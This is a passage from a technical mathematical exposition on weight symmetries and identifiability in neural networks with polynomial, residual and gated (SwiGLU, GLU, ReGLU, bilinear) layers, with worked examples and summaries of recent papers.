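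In the opening example, the fibre contains exactly 12 weight settings with three hidden units: the six orderings of f and the six orderings of g. The intertwiner group accounts for half of them. Each of the three classes needs at least one unit, so no smaller GELU layer can compute this function. The extra symmetry therefore doesn't come from redundant units.

This conclusion holds even if the two networks are only known to agree on a small ball of inputs, because GELU and SiLU are analytic and so layers that agree on a ball agree everywhere. Two ReLU layers can agree on a ball and differ outside it. The argument for this conclusion doesn't extend to deeper networks, where a unit's pre-activation is no longer linear along a line of inputs. None of the theorems above rules out further symmetries in deep GELU or SiLU networks.

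## What symmetries do networks with quadratic and polynomial activations have?

The intertwiner group accounts for every function-preserving change to a generic layer of ReLU, GELU or SiLU units, but it misses almost all such changes to a layer with the activation x² and one output, even when the weights are generic. A higher degree, more outputs or lower-order terms can remove some or all of these extra symmetries. Researchers study polynomial activations partly because polynomials can approximate any continuous activation on a bounded range, and partly because algebra can settle questions about polynomial networks that are still open for deep GELU networks.

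### Powers

For k at least 2, the intertwiner group of x^k contains the permutations and all nonzero rescalings. The network's function stays the same if we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a nonzero c and divide its outgoing weights by c^k.

In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) apply these changes separately in each hidden layer, so each hidden unit has one free scale, as with ReLU.

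### Rotating the units of a quadratic layer

Take a layer with the activation x², no biases and one output. Its function is

f(x) = Σ_i a_i (w_i·x)² = xᵀWᵀdiag(a)Wx,

where the rows of W are the incoming weight vectors and diag(a) is the diagonal matrix of outgoing weights. As Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, point out, the weights affect the function only through the symmetric matrix Q = Wᵀdiag(a)W. Many choices of W give the same Q. If a matrix G satisfies

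Gᵀdiag(a)G = diag(a),

then replacing W by GW leaves Q unchanged.

The simplest example is the identity

x_1² + x_2² = ½(x_1 + x_2)² + ½(x_1 − x_2)².

The units on the left have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights of 1. The units on the right have incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and outgoing weights of ½. No reordering or rescaling turns one pair into the other. If we keep the outgoing weights at 1, the new incoming vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are the old ones rotated by 45 degrees, with one also reversed. Any other angle works too, so the equivalent layers form a continuous family.

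When every outgoing weight is 1, the condition on G becomes GᵀG = I, and the solutions form the *orthogonal group*, which contains all rotations and reflections. When the outgoing weights have mixed signs, the solutions form an *indefinite orthogonal group*. For example,

x_1² − x_2² = (1.25x_1 + 0.75x_2)² − (0.75x_1 + 1.25x_2)².

In the orthogonal case, the squared lengths of the incoming vectors always add up to the trace of Q, so the vectors are bounded. In the indefinite case, they can grow without limit. For example, the function x_1² − x_2² is also the difference of two units with incoming weights of about (74.21, 74.20) and (74.20, 74.21), whose large outputs almost cancel.

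*Quotient Dynamics, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Positive Quadratic Networks* (Cheng, 2026) proves that there are no further equivalent weights when all the outgoing weights equal 1 and the incoming vectors are linearly independent. The argument also works for mixed signs. If W and W′ give the same Q, their rows span the same space, so W′ = GW for some invertible G. Then Wᵀ(Gᵀdiag(a)G − diag(a))W = 0, and because the rows of W are independent, Gᵀdiag(a)G = diag(a). If the outgoing weights may also vary, rescalings and permutations give the remaining equivalent weights.

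*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2025) gives the dimension of the group of matrices G as n(n − 1)/2 for n hidden units. With 768 inputs and 768 units, the layer has 590,592 weights, but Q has only 295,296 independent entries. Rescaling accounts for 768 of the redundant dimensions and rotations for the other 294,528. If all the outgoing weights are positive and W is invertible, we can give one hidden unit any incoming direction and adjust the other units to preserve the function.

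None of these rotations is in the intertwiner group. Squaring (z_1 + z_2)/√2 gives ½z_1² + z_1z_2 + ½z_2², and no weighted sum of z_1² and z_2² contains the cross term z_1z_2. The second unit produces the opposite cross term, and the two cancel when the outgoing weights are equal. The intertwiner group contains only changes that work for all outgoing weights, but G depends on those weights. The sign flips of GELU units also depend on the outgoing weights. Generic weights never allow those flips, whereas every quadratic layer with one output and at least two units has a continuous family of matrices G.

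Dong and Cheng's general framework covers activations that allow positive rescaling, but only at weights where no other continuous change preserves the function. With the activation x², one output and two or more hidden units, no weights meet this condition, because the rotations also preserve the function. Their separate analysis of the quadratic case in terms of Q doesn't depend on this condition.

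### A second output

Suppose the layer has a second output with outgoing weights a_i′. A rotation then has to preserve both outputs. For example, suppose the outputs are x_1² + x_2² and x_1² + 3x_2², and we replace the two units by u = (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and v = (x_1 − x_2)/√2. The first output becomes u² + v², but the second becomes 2u² + 2v² − 2uv, and no weighted sum of u² and v² can produce the −2uv term.

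In general, G must satisfy both Gᵀdiag(a)G = diag(a) and Gᵀdiag(a′)G = diag(a′). If no a_i is zero, combining the equations shows that G commutes with the diagonal matrix of the ratios a_i′/a_i. When these ratios all differ, only diagonal matrices commute with it, and a diagonal G satisfies the first equation only if its diagonal entries are 1 or −1. The rotations are then no longer symmetries, which leaves only the intertwiner group. If two units have the same ratio, rotations that mix them are still symmetries.

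We can even read the incoming weights from the function. Suppose two outputs have the matrices

- Q_1 with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2)
- Q_2 with rows (1, 1) and (1, 4)

Then Q_1⁻¹Q_2 has rows (1, −2) and (0, 3). Its left eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue 3. The eigenvectors are the incoming directions, and the eigenvalues are the ratios a_i′/a_i. The outputs are therefore (x_1 + x_2)² + x_2² and (x_1 + x_2)² + 3x_2². The method finds coordinates in which both quadratic forms are diagonal. A single form is diagonal in many coordinate systems, but two forms usually share only one, apart from the order and scale of the axes.

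### Tensor decompositions and Kruskal's condition

For one output, Q is the sum of the rank-one matrices a_i w_i w_iᵀ. Finding the hidden units means splitting Q into such matrices, which can be done in infinitely many ways if Q has rank 2 or more. With several outputs, we can stack their matrices into an array with three indices, like the interaction tensor of a bilinear layer. Each hidden unit contributes a *rank-one tensor*, the analogue of a rank-one matrix, in which every entry is a product of three numbers, one from the unit's outgoing vector and two from its incoming vector. Unlike a matrix of rank 2 or more, a sum of rank-one tensors with three or more indices often has only one decomposition.

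The tensor for a layer with the activation x^k has k input indices, plus an output index if the layer has several outputs. A cubic layer's tensor therefore has three indices even with a single output. Usevich and colleagues use the fact that the weights are identifiable up to permutation and rescaling if and only if the tensor has a unique decomposition of this form.

Kruskal's theorem gives a condition that guarantees uniqueness. The *Kruskal rank* of a list of vectors is the largest number r such that every r of them are linearly independent. The vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) have ordinary rank 2, because some two of them are independent, but Kruskal rank 1, because the first two are not. Let κ_in be the Kruskal rank of the incoming vectors and κ_out that of the outgoing vectors. In the version that Usevich and colleagues prove for layers without biases, the weights are identifiable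 if κ_in is at least 2, κ_out is at least 1 and

κ_out + k·κ_in ≥ 2n + k.

The table applies this to layers with two units whose incoming vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so κ_in = 2.

| outputs | κ_out | left side | right side | condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1² + x_2² | 1 | 5 | 6 | no |
| x_1² + x_2² and 2x_1² + 2x_2² | 1 | 5 | 6 | no |
| x_1² + x_2² and x_1² + 3x_2² | 2 | 6 | 6 | yes |
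| x_1³ + x_2³ | 1 | 7 | 7 | yes |

In the second row, the extra output is a multiple of the first, so it adds no information and the rotations still leave the function unchanged. The last row shows that a cubic layer doesn't need a second output to rule out these rotations.

Some quadratic layers are unidentifiable no matter how many outputs they have. With two inputs, every quadratic function is a combination of x_1², x_1x_2 and x_2². The squares of three units can produce all of these combinations if no two of the units have proportional incoming weights, so any other three units that meet this condition could replace them. More generally, Usevich and colleagues note that a quadratic layer with d inputs can't be identifiable if it has more than d(d + 1)/2 units.

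Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is too strict for wide layers. For generic weights, each Kruskal rank is the smaller of the number of units and the number of entries in each vector. With 768 inputs, 3,072 units and 768 outputs, the condition requires degree at least 8. But Arjevani and colleagues use later results on tensors to show that generic cubic layers with 768 inputs and one output are identifiable with up to 98,688 units.

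If the degree is at least 2n − 1, the weights are identifiable exactly when no outgoing vector is zero and no two incoming vectors are proportional. This result needs no genericity assumption, and both conditions can be checked for a given layer.

### Deep networks of powers

*On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) proposed measuring a network's expressive power by the dimension of the set of functions it can compute. Each independent continuous symmetry lowers this dimension by one. Usevich and colleagues credit this paper with the conjecture that, for any choice of widths, rescaling is the only continuous symmetry once the degree is high enough. Finkel and colleagues later proved the conjecture with a required degree that grows with the square of the width, and Usevich and colleagues reduced this to a linear bound.

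Their main theorem deduces the result for a deep network from its pairs of consecutive layers. Call an architecture *finitely identifiable* if, for generic weights, only finitely many weight settings compute the same function, not counting permutations and rescalings. A deep network without biases has this property if every pair of consecutive layers does when we treat it as a network of its own. The pair's number of inputs must be set to the smallest width up to that point in the full network. Combined with Kruskal's condition, this gives explicit requirements on the degree in each hidden layer:

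| widths | sufficient degree |
|---|---|
| never increasing, all at least 2 | 2 |
| the same, but with one output | 2, and 3 in the last hidden layer |
| narrowing to width m, then widening | 2 up to the bottleneck, then at least (layer width)/(m − 1) |
| any widths of at least 2 | 2 × (layer width) − 1 |

For instance, a hidden layer of width 12 that follows a bottleneck of width 5 needs degree 3. With biases, the requirement in the last row rises to 2 × (layer width) + 1.

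Gegenfurtner and colleagues showed that checking consecutive pairs of layers isn't enough for ReLU networks. The theorem for powers avoids this problem partly because it covers only generic weights and guarantees only that the number of alternatives is finite. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that generic weights have no alternatives under the same assumptions.

Special weights can have alternatives that compute the same function. Usevich and colleagues give the example of a network with two quadratic hidden layers of width 2 and the outputs (x_1² + x_2²)² and (x_1² − x_2²)². The difference between these outputs is also a square, (2x_1x_2)². The second hidden layer can therefore square any two of the functions x_1² + x_2², x_1² − x_2² and 2x_1x_2, and the output layer can get the third square by adding or subtracting the other two.

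| functions squared in the second layer | functions squared in the first layer |
|---|---|
| x_1² + x_2² and x_1² − x_2² | x_1 and x_2 |
| x_1² + x_2² and 2x_1x_2 | x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2 |
| x_1² − x_2² and 2x_1x_2 | x_1 + ix_2 and x_1 − ix_2 |

Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, allows complex weights and proves that there are exactly three inequivalent weight settings. The third requires complex weights, so a network with real weights has two. In all three, every unit is active, no two units in a layer have proportional incoming weights, and rescaling is the only small change of the weights that preserves the function. Inspecting one setting therefore gives no sign that another exists.

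Graziani points out that this construction works only for squares. A version of Fermat's Last Theorem for polynomials implies that if A and B are not proportional and k is at least 3, a combination of A^k and B^k is a k-th power only if it is a multiple of A^k or B^k. Other coincidences occur at higher degrees. Graziani cites a function with three inputs that can be written as a sum of 14 eighth powers in two ways that share no units.

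If a deep network's activation is a k-th power, with k large enough compared with the widths, then for generic weights all settings that compute the same function are equivalent. The proof mainly uses a 1979 theorem by Newman and Slater: if no two of N polynomials are proportional, their k-th powers are linearly independent whenever k > N(N − 2). Suppose two networks with n units in their last hidden layer compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of up to 2n k-th powers that equals zero. By the theorem, the powers can cancel only if the pre-activations in one network are multiples of those in the other. This matches the units of the last hidden layer, and we can repeat the argument for the layer before.

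### Adding lower-order terms

Most polynomials don't allow rescaling. For σ(z) = z³ + z², the equation σ(λz) = μσ(z) requires μ = λ³ and μ = λ², so λ = 1. For z³ + z it requires λ³ = λ, so a sign flip remains. Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger statement for networks without biases. Suppose σ(0) = 0 and the terms of the two highest degrees in σ are both nonzero. Then σ(p) and σ(q) are never proportional if p and q are different nonzero polynomials with no constant term, such as the pre-activations of two units deep in a network.

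But removing the rescaling is not enough to make the weights identifiable. Take σ(z) = z² + z and a layer that computes σ(x_1) + σ(x_2). The same function is

1.96·σ((3x_1 + 4x_2)/7) + 0.04·σ(4x_1 − 3x_2).

A suitable combination of rotation and rescaling preserves the function here, although neither does so alone. For all but a few new pairs of perpendicular directions, one choice of lengths also reproduces the linear part x_1 + x_2. With n linearly independent units and one output, the linear term lowers the dimension of the fibre by n, from n(n + 1)/2 to n(n − 1)/2, which is the same number of dimensions that rescaling contributed.

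At higher degrees, these combinations disappear for generic weights. One example is a single hidden layer with the activation z⁵ + z⁴. The degree-5 part of its function is what a layer with the same weights and the activation z⁵ would compute. If that part determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling, then apart from permuting units, we can only multiply a unit's incoming weights by some c and divide its outgoing weights by c⁵. Keeping the degree-4 part unchanged requires dividing the outgoing weights by c⁴, so c = 1.

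Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, extend this idea to deep networks. They choose an activation with exponents spaced so widely that parts of the network's output match the outputs of networks whose activation is a single power, and show that only finitely many rescalings leave all these parts unchanged. So generic weights have finitely many equivalents for this activation, and the same holds for almost every polynomial of the same degree. The set of functions the network can compute therefore has as many dimensions as there are weights. The proof needs a degree of about 110 billion for two hidden layers of width 2, but the paper describes its bound as probably very loose.

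Kohn and colleagues then asked which weights the finite fibres contain. They conjectured an analogue of Newman and Slater's theorem in which a generic polynomial replaces the power and the polynomials inside it only have to be distinct and nonconstant. For one hidden layer of n units, they proved what they needed for generic activations of degree at least 7n². They also found specific activations that work at any depth, such as (z² + z)⁹ for hidden layers of width up to 2. Applying z² + z to two different pre-activations never gives proportional results, so the ninth powers are independent by Newman and Slater's theorem.

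Chang and Hendi (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree*, proved a version of the conjecture that is strong enough for networks of any depth. Let D be the largest width among the input and hidden layers. In a network without biases, with a generic activation of degree at least 10D² − 9D + 4 and σ(0) = 0, the weights are identifiable up to permutation unless some unit has only zero incoming or only zero outgoing weights, or two units in a layer have the same incoming weights. The result covers every other weight setting, not just generic ones, so exceptional cases like the one with three inequivalent settings don't occur. The required degree is 26 when D = 2 and about 94 million when D = 3,072.

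Biases can restore the rescaling symmetry. Take the activation z² + 2z, which equals (z + 1)² − 1. If we replace a unit's bias b with c(b + 1) − 1, multiply its incoming weights by c, and divide its outgoing weights by c², the output changes only by a constant, which an output bias can absorb. Every quadratic activation is a shifted square plus a constant, so the same method works for all of them. A polynomial of higher degree usually isn't a shifted power, but Kohn and colleagues say that networks with biases need a stronger independence statement, in which the constant 1 is added to the list of functions.

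These theorems don't settle the question for deep GELU networks, even though polynomials can approximate GELU. Shahverdi and colleagues sketch an argument that finite fibres should also hold for almost all smooth activations, but leave the rigorous proof for later. Even a proof for almost all activations would not establish whether GELU is one of the exceptions.

### Residual networks

Residual connections can remove even the permutation symmetries. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks Are Generically Identifiable*, study networks of constant width in which each layer changes the vector h to h + σ(Wh + b). They prove that, for a generic activation of degree at least 5 and generic weights, no other weights compute the same function. With the activation x^k, for k at least 3, the only change that preserves the function of a network with generic weights is flipping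 the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias, and this works only when k is even. Without biases, the result for x^k also holds for k = 2. Unlike the theorems for plain networks, these don't require the degree to grow with the width.

The smallest case has one unit per layer, two layers and the activation x². Without residual connections or biases, weights a and b give the function (b(ax)²)² = a⁴b²x⁴. The weights (1, 2) and (2, ½) both give 4x⁴. With residual connections, the function is

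x + (a² + b²)x² + 2a²b²x³ + a⁴b²x⁴.

If a and b are not zero, the coefficients determine both numbers except for their signs. Twice the last coefficient divided by the one before it equals a², and the coefficient of x² then gives b². For (1, 2) the coefficients are 1, 5, 8 and 4, so a² = 2 × 4/8 = 1 and b² = 5 − 1 = 4.

For larger networks, the proof starts at the last layer and works backwards. The activation raises the degree of its input enough that the output's highest-degree terms can come only from the last layer's activations, not from the residual connection. These terms determine the last layer's pre-activations, up to sign for even powers. Subtracting the last layer's activations from the output leaves the output of the previous layer, and the same argument applies to that layer.

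Exceptional weights can still have larger fibres. In the small example, (a, 0) and (0, a) give the same function, x + a²x². Dahlgren and colleagues also describe a quadratic network of width 2 in which both layers add a multiple of x_1² to the second coordinate. Only the sum of the two multiples affects the function, so the equivalent weights form a continuous family.

This result does not apply to the MLP blocks of a transformer. In the networks that Dahlgren and colleagues study, each layer has only one weight matrix, and unit i adds its activation directly to coordinate i of the vector, so reordering the units would send their activations to the wrong coordinates. A transformer block has a second matrix, W_out, between its hidden units and the residual stream, so the permutations remain symmetries, as do any rescalings that the activation allows.

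## Which parts of a SwiGLU layer can be rescaled?

Each hidden unit of an ordinary MLP receives one number from the input. A unit in a gated MLP receives two, the gate pre-activation p_i = g_i·x and the value q_i = u_i·x, and its activation is σ(p_i)q_i. A symmetry can treat the two branches differently, so the equation that defines the intertwiner group now needs three invertible n × n matrices instead of two:

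σ(Ap) ⊙ (Bq) = C(σ(p) ⊙ q) for all vectors p and q of n numbers.

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Given a solution (A, B, C), we replace W_gate by AW_gate, W_up by BW_up and W_down by W_down C⁻¹. The first two changes multiply the hidden activation vector by C, and the third cancels C.

### Solving the two-branch equation

Both sides are linear in q, so the proof needs neither derivatives nor continuity, only that σ is not constant:

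1. Let q have a 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Row i of the equation becomes b_ij σ((Ap)_i) = c_ij σ(p_j).
2. B is invertible, so row i of B has some nonzero entry b_ij. For that j, σ((Ap)_i) depends only on p_j.
3. Suppose a_ik is nonzero for some other k. Changing p_k alone then moves (Ap)_i through every real number while σ((Ap)_i) stays the same, so σ is constant. Since it isn't, a_ij is the only nonzero entry in row i of A.
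4. The same reasoning applies to every nonzero entry in row i of B, so there can be only one, in the same position as in A. By step 1, row i of C has its only nonzero entry there too.

All three matrices are therefore monomial, and they share one permutation. Apart from that permutation, each unit's gate input is multiplied by a factor λ, its value by κ and its activation by c, where κσ(λz) = cσ(z) for every z. Dividing by κ and setting μ = c/κ gives σ(λz) = μσ(z), the same scalar equation as for an ordinary layer.

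For SiLU, the only solution is λ = μ = 1. The value factor κ doesn't appear in the scalar equation, so it can be any nonzero number. The full solution is

A = P and B = C = DP,

where P is any permutation matrix and D is any invertible diagonal matrix. Apart from reordering the units, we can multiply each u_i by a nonzero κ_i and divide a_i by the same κ_i, but we must leave g_i alone. If the layer has biases, the value bias scales with u_i and the gate bias doesn't change.

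The scaling factor can be negative, unlike in an ordinary ReLU MLP, because no nonlinearity acts on the value. Replacing u_i by −u_i negates the unit's activation, and replacing a_i by −a_i restores its contribution to the output.

### Other gates

The same derivation covers the other gated layers, because only the scalar equation depends on the activation. In every row of the table, the value factor κ can be any nonzero number. The gated linear unit (GLU) uses a sigmoid gate. Shazeer credits it to Dauphin and colleagues, who also suggested leaving out the activation and attributed the resulting bilinear layer to Mnih and Hinton.

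| layer | gate activation | gate factor λ | divide a_i by | free scales per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | sigmoid | 1 | κ | 1 |
| GEGLU | GELU | 1 | κ | 1 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU | 1 | κ | 1 |
| ReGLU | ReLU | any positive number | λκ | 2 |
| bilinear | none | any nonzero number | λκ | 2 |

In a ReGLU layer, for instance, we can triple g_i and multiply u_i by −2 if we divide a_i by −6. We can choose the factors for g_i and u_i independently, so a ReGLU unit has one more free scale than a SwiGLU unit. The bilinear row leaves out swapping the gate and value branches because it lists only changes that keep them separate.

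Shazeer's general definition of SwiGLU includes Swish's adjustable slope β, but the transformer version fixes β at 1. If each unit had its own trainable β, its gate could be rescaled too, as in an ordinary Swish layer.

### Why papers give different groups

Recent papers describe the symmetries of SwiGLU in three ways. Each is correct for the changes it considers, but some cover only part of the symmetry group.

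Two papers mention only permutations. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* proves that reordering the hidden units preserves the function, and notes that replacing the permutation with a general orthogonal matrix does not. But the paper applies that matrix to both branches at once, so it doesn't test changes to the value branch alone.

Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, use permutations to disguise a model's weights. A client sends a server rotated versions of its text embeddings, together with weights rewritten to work on them, so the server can run most of the model without seeing the original embeddings. In Llama's SwiGLU layers, the client also reorders the hidden units, using the same matrix for the gate, the value and their product (A = B = C). This leaves only permutations, since λ = 1 then forces κ = 1. Their method needs a change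 that preserves the function, but not a complete list of such changes.

Other papers allow only positive factors. Kim states the rescaling of u_i and a_i for c > 0, but the proof only cancels c against 1/c, which also works for negative c. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, designs optimisers around continuous symmetries and measures movement along a rescaling by the logarithms of weight lengths. Positive factors suit this purpose because they are the part of the group that continuous changes can reach from the original weights. A path from 1 to a negative factor would have to pass through zero, where the unit's value disappears and no outgoing weight can restore it.

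The third description allows all nonzero factors. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives it for gated layers in general, with the value branch scaled by any invertible diagonal matrix. For SwiGLU, these scalings and the permutations make up the whole symmetry group. For ReGLU, the description omits the separate scaling of the gate.

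*Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) gives one formula containing both the permutation and the diagonal matrix, which matches the solution above. The paper uses the symmetry to make stored models smaller, and its strictest tests allow only scaling factors that are powers of two. A computer can usually multiply a stored weight by 2 or 1/2 exactly, but multiplying by 3 or 1/3 may require rounding. Even with powers of two, Koike-Akino checks the outputs after storage, because the order in which a computer adds numbers can affect the result.

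### What the weights of a SwiGLU unit determine

Write the contribution of unit i as

SiLU(g_i·x) · (a_i u_iᵀ)x.

The matrix a_i u_iᵀ has rank one, and its entry in row k and column j is the product of entry k of a_i and entry j of u_i. Multiplying this matrix by x gives the vector the unit would add to the output if SiLU(g_i·x) were 1, and the gate multiplies that vector by SiLU(g_i·x). Rescaling changes u_i and a_i but leaves a_i u_iᵀ the same.

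In this example, a unit has two inputs and two outputs, and we multiply its value vector by −2. The activations and outputs in the table are for the input x = (2, −1).

| quantity | before | after |
|---|---|---|
| gate vector g | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| value vector u | (3, 4) | (−6, −8) |
| down vector a | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| gate pre-activation | 1 | 1 |
| value | 2 | −4 |
| activation | 1.462 | −2.924 |
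| output | (2.924, 0) | (2.924, 0) |
| rows of auᵀ | (6, 8) and (0, 0) | (6, 8) and (0, 0) |
| cosine between u and a | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| cosine between g and u | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| cosine between g and a | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The gate can't be rescaled in the same way. Doubling g and halving a in the original unit changes the first output from 2.924 to 3.523, and negating both changes it to 1.076.

Three things keep their meaning under rescaling:

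- **The gate vector g_i**, including its length and sign. Its direction determines which inputs open the gate, and its length determines how sharply the gate opens.
- **The matrix a_i u_iᵀ.** It determines u_i and a_i except for the factor κ_i. The product of their lengths is an invariant, which is 10 in the example, but neither length is.
- **The cosine between u_i and a_i**, including its sign. In a transformer both vectors have the width of the residual stream, so we can compare them. If the gate's output is positive, a positive cosine means that the unit strengthens the component of the input along u_i, and a negative cosine means that it weakens it.

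Replacing u_i and a_i by −u_i and −a_i leaves the layer's function unchanged but reverses the signs of the cosine between g_i and u_i, the cosine between g_i and a_i, and the unit's activation. These signs are therefore only conventions. The absolute values of both cosines are invariant, and so is the product of the two cosines.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sorts gated units into six classes, according to which of the vectors g_i, u_i and a_i are parallel or perpendicular. Neither property depends on the vectors' lengths or signs, so rescaling a unit doesn't change its class. A finer classification that used the sign of the cosine between g_i and u_i would need a rule for choosing the sign of u_i.

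In many transformers, the MLP's input first passes through RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. We can double one coordinate's gain and halve the matching entry of every g_i and u_i without changing the MLP's output. In the example, doing this for the first coordinate changes u from (3, 4) to (1.5, 4), so its cosine with a drops from 0.60 to 0.35. This symmetry acts on the input coordinates, so it isn't part of the group derived above. To stop the cosines from depending on this choice of gains, we can multiply the gains into g_i and u_i and set every gain to 1 before computing them, as Li and Shen do before they align two models.

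### Flipping several gates together

As in an ordinary layer, the input can't produce every combination of p and q. Shazeer's SwiGLU layer has 768 inputs and 2,048 hidden units, so p and q have 4,096 entries in total but together vary in at most 768 dimensions. The layer may therefore have symmetries that the two-branch equation doesn't cover.

One of them comes from the identity SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, which also allows sign flips in ordinary SiLU layers. If we replace g_i by −g_i, the unit's contribution falls by a_i(g_i·x)(u_i·x). We can therefore negate the gates of a whole set of units without changing the function if

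Σ a_i(g_i·x)(u_i·x) = 0 for every x,

where the sum runs over the units in the set. The value and down vectors stay the same.

Consider the layer

f(x) = SiLU(x_1)x_2 − SiLU(x_2)x_1.

Its gate vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its value vectors are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and its outgoing weights are 1 and −1. The sum in the condition is x_1x_2 − x_2x_1, which is zero, so we can flip both gates. At x = (1, 2):

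| gates | first unit | second unit | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1.462 | −1.762 | −0.299 |
| both flipped | −0.538 | 0.238 | −0.299 |
| only the first flipped | −0.538 | −1.762 | −2.299 |

Reordering neurons or rescaling the value branch can't turn the first row into the second, because the second row's gate vectors, (−1, 0) and (0, −1), don't occur in the original layer.

For two units, the condition is very restrictive. The products (g_1·x)(u_1·x) and (g_2·x)(u_2·x) must be proportional, and a product of two linear functions determines its factors except for their order and scale. So either the two gates are parallel and the two values are parallel, or the second unit's gate is parallel to the first unit's value and vice versa, as in the example. Larger sets have more possibilities. We can flip all three gates in

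SiLU(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2) − SiLU(x_1)x_1 + SiLU(x_2)x_2,

because (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2) − x_1² + x_2² = 0.

Generic weights do not satisfy the condition for any set of units. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, each output gives a quadratic function with 295,296 coefficients. With one equation per coefficient, a set of units would have to satisfy about 227 million equations, compared with 589,824 in an ordinary SiLU layer of the same size.

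GELU and ReLU gates allow the same flips under the same condition because they satisfy the same identity. The condition is different for a sigmoid gate, whose outputs at z and −z add up to 1. Negating both g_i and a_i then lowers the unit's contribution by a_i(u_i·x), so we can do this for a set of units without changing the layer's function if the matrices a_i u_iᵀ sum to zero over the set.

### Does the function determine the weights?

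For gated layers, there seems to be no published counterpart to the identifiability theorems for ReLU, tanh and polynomial networks. The closest statement comes from research on copying a model's weights by querying it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) assumes that the function of a SwiGLU layer without biases determines each unit's gate vector g_i and matrix a_i u_iᵀ, up to the order of the units. This fails for some weight settings, where flipping the signs of several gate vectors together changes these pairs but preserves the function.

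A related attack suggests a way to find out exactly when it is true. Shi and Fu recover single SwiGLU and GEGLU layers in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), partly by comparing a layer's outputs at x and −x. For a SwiGLU layer without biases, the identities for SiLU give

- f(x) + f(−x) = Σ a_i(g_i·x)(u_i·x)
- f(x) − f(−x) = Σ a_i(u_i·x)(g_i·x)tanh(g_i·x/2).

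The first sum is the function of a bilinear layer with the same weights. It is also the sum in the condition for flips, taken over all the units. The second sum doesn't change when we negate a gate, because z·tanh(z/2) is the same at z and −z.

These formulas lead to a short proof of what the function determines. Put units in the same class if their gates are equal or opposite, leaving out units with a zero gate, which contribute nothing. For each class, add up the matrices a_i u_iᵀ to get a total T. Now suppose that two layers compute the same function:

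1. Subtract the second formula for one layer from that for the other. The result is a sum over classes of (ΔT)x multiplied by (g·x)tanh(g·x/2), and it equals zero for every x. Here ΔT is the difference between the two layers' totals for that class, and a missing class has a total of zero.
2. Move along a line x = tv through the origin. For almost every direction v, the numbers s = g·v are nonzero and differ in absolute value from class to class.
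3. Extend t to complex numbers. The function tanh(st/2) becomes infinite at t = iπ/s, so the class with the largest absolute value of s has the singularity closest to zero. No other class can cancel it, so (ΔT)v = 0 for that class.
4. Remove that class and repeat. Since (ΔT)v = 0 for almost every v, every ΔT is zero.

Two bias-free SwiGLU layers compute the same function if and only if their class totals match and their sums Σ a_i(g_i·x)(u_i·x) are equal. The same proof works for GELU gates, except that in step 3 we compare how fast Gaussian curves of different widths decay.

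With generic weights, each class contains a single unit. Any other layer of the same width that computes the same function must have exactly one unit in each class, with the same matrix a_i u_iᵀ and either the same gate or the opposite one. No set of gates satisfies the condition for a flip, so the gates must be the same. A generic SwiGLU layer is therefore identifiable up to permutations and nonzero rescalings of the value branch, and the two-branch equation gives its whole fibre. The function of Shazeer's layer depends on 4,716,544 numbers: its 4,718,592 weights minus one scale for each of its 2,048 units.

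Special weights can have much larger fibres. If K units share the same gate vector, their contribution depends on their value and down vectors only through the sum of their matrices a_i u_iᵀ. Together they compute a linear map multiplied by one gate, so we can mix their value vectors with any invertible K × K matrix if we apply its inverse to their down vectors. All K units may still be necessary, because the sum of their matrices can have rank K, whereas an ordinary layer has this freedom only when some of its units are redundant.

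The proof assumes we know the layer's function for all inputs, but RMSNorm keeps the layer's inputs inside a ball. If the normalised inputs fill this ball, knowing the function there is enough, because SiLU is analytic. The proof also treats the layer in isolation. In a transformer, someone who sees only the final output also has to work out what attention and the other layers contribute.

Zheng and colleagues recovered single synthetic blocks from the output for the last token alone. Each block had attention, two normalisation layers and a ReLU or SwiGLU MLP, and the largest SwiGLU block had 1,049,088 parameters. On new inputs, the relative error of the copies' outputs was at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic and about 0.8% in the 16-bit format BF16. They also report that Lin and colleagues recovered equivalent versions of small SwiGLU transformers with several layers, using high-precision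 access to the final residual vectors. Recovering one set of weights that reproduces a network doesn't rule out others, so it remains open whether deep SwiGLU networks have further symmetries.

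## What larger freedoms do bilinear layers have, and what fixes their function?

A bilinear layer is a gated MLP with no nonlinearity on the gate, so it computes

f(x) = Σ_i a_i(g_i·x)(u_i·x).

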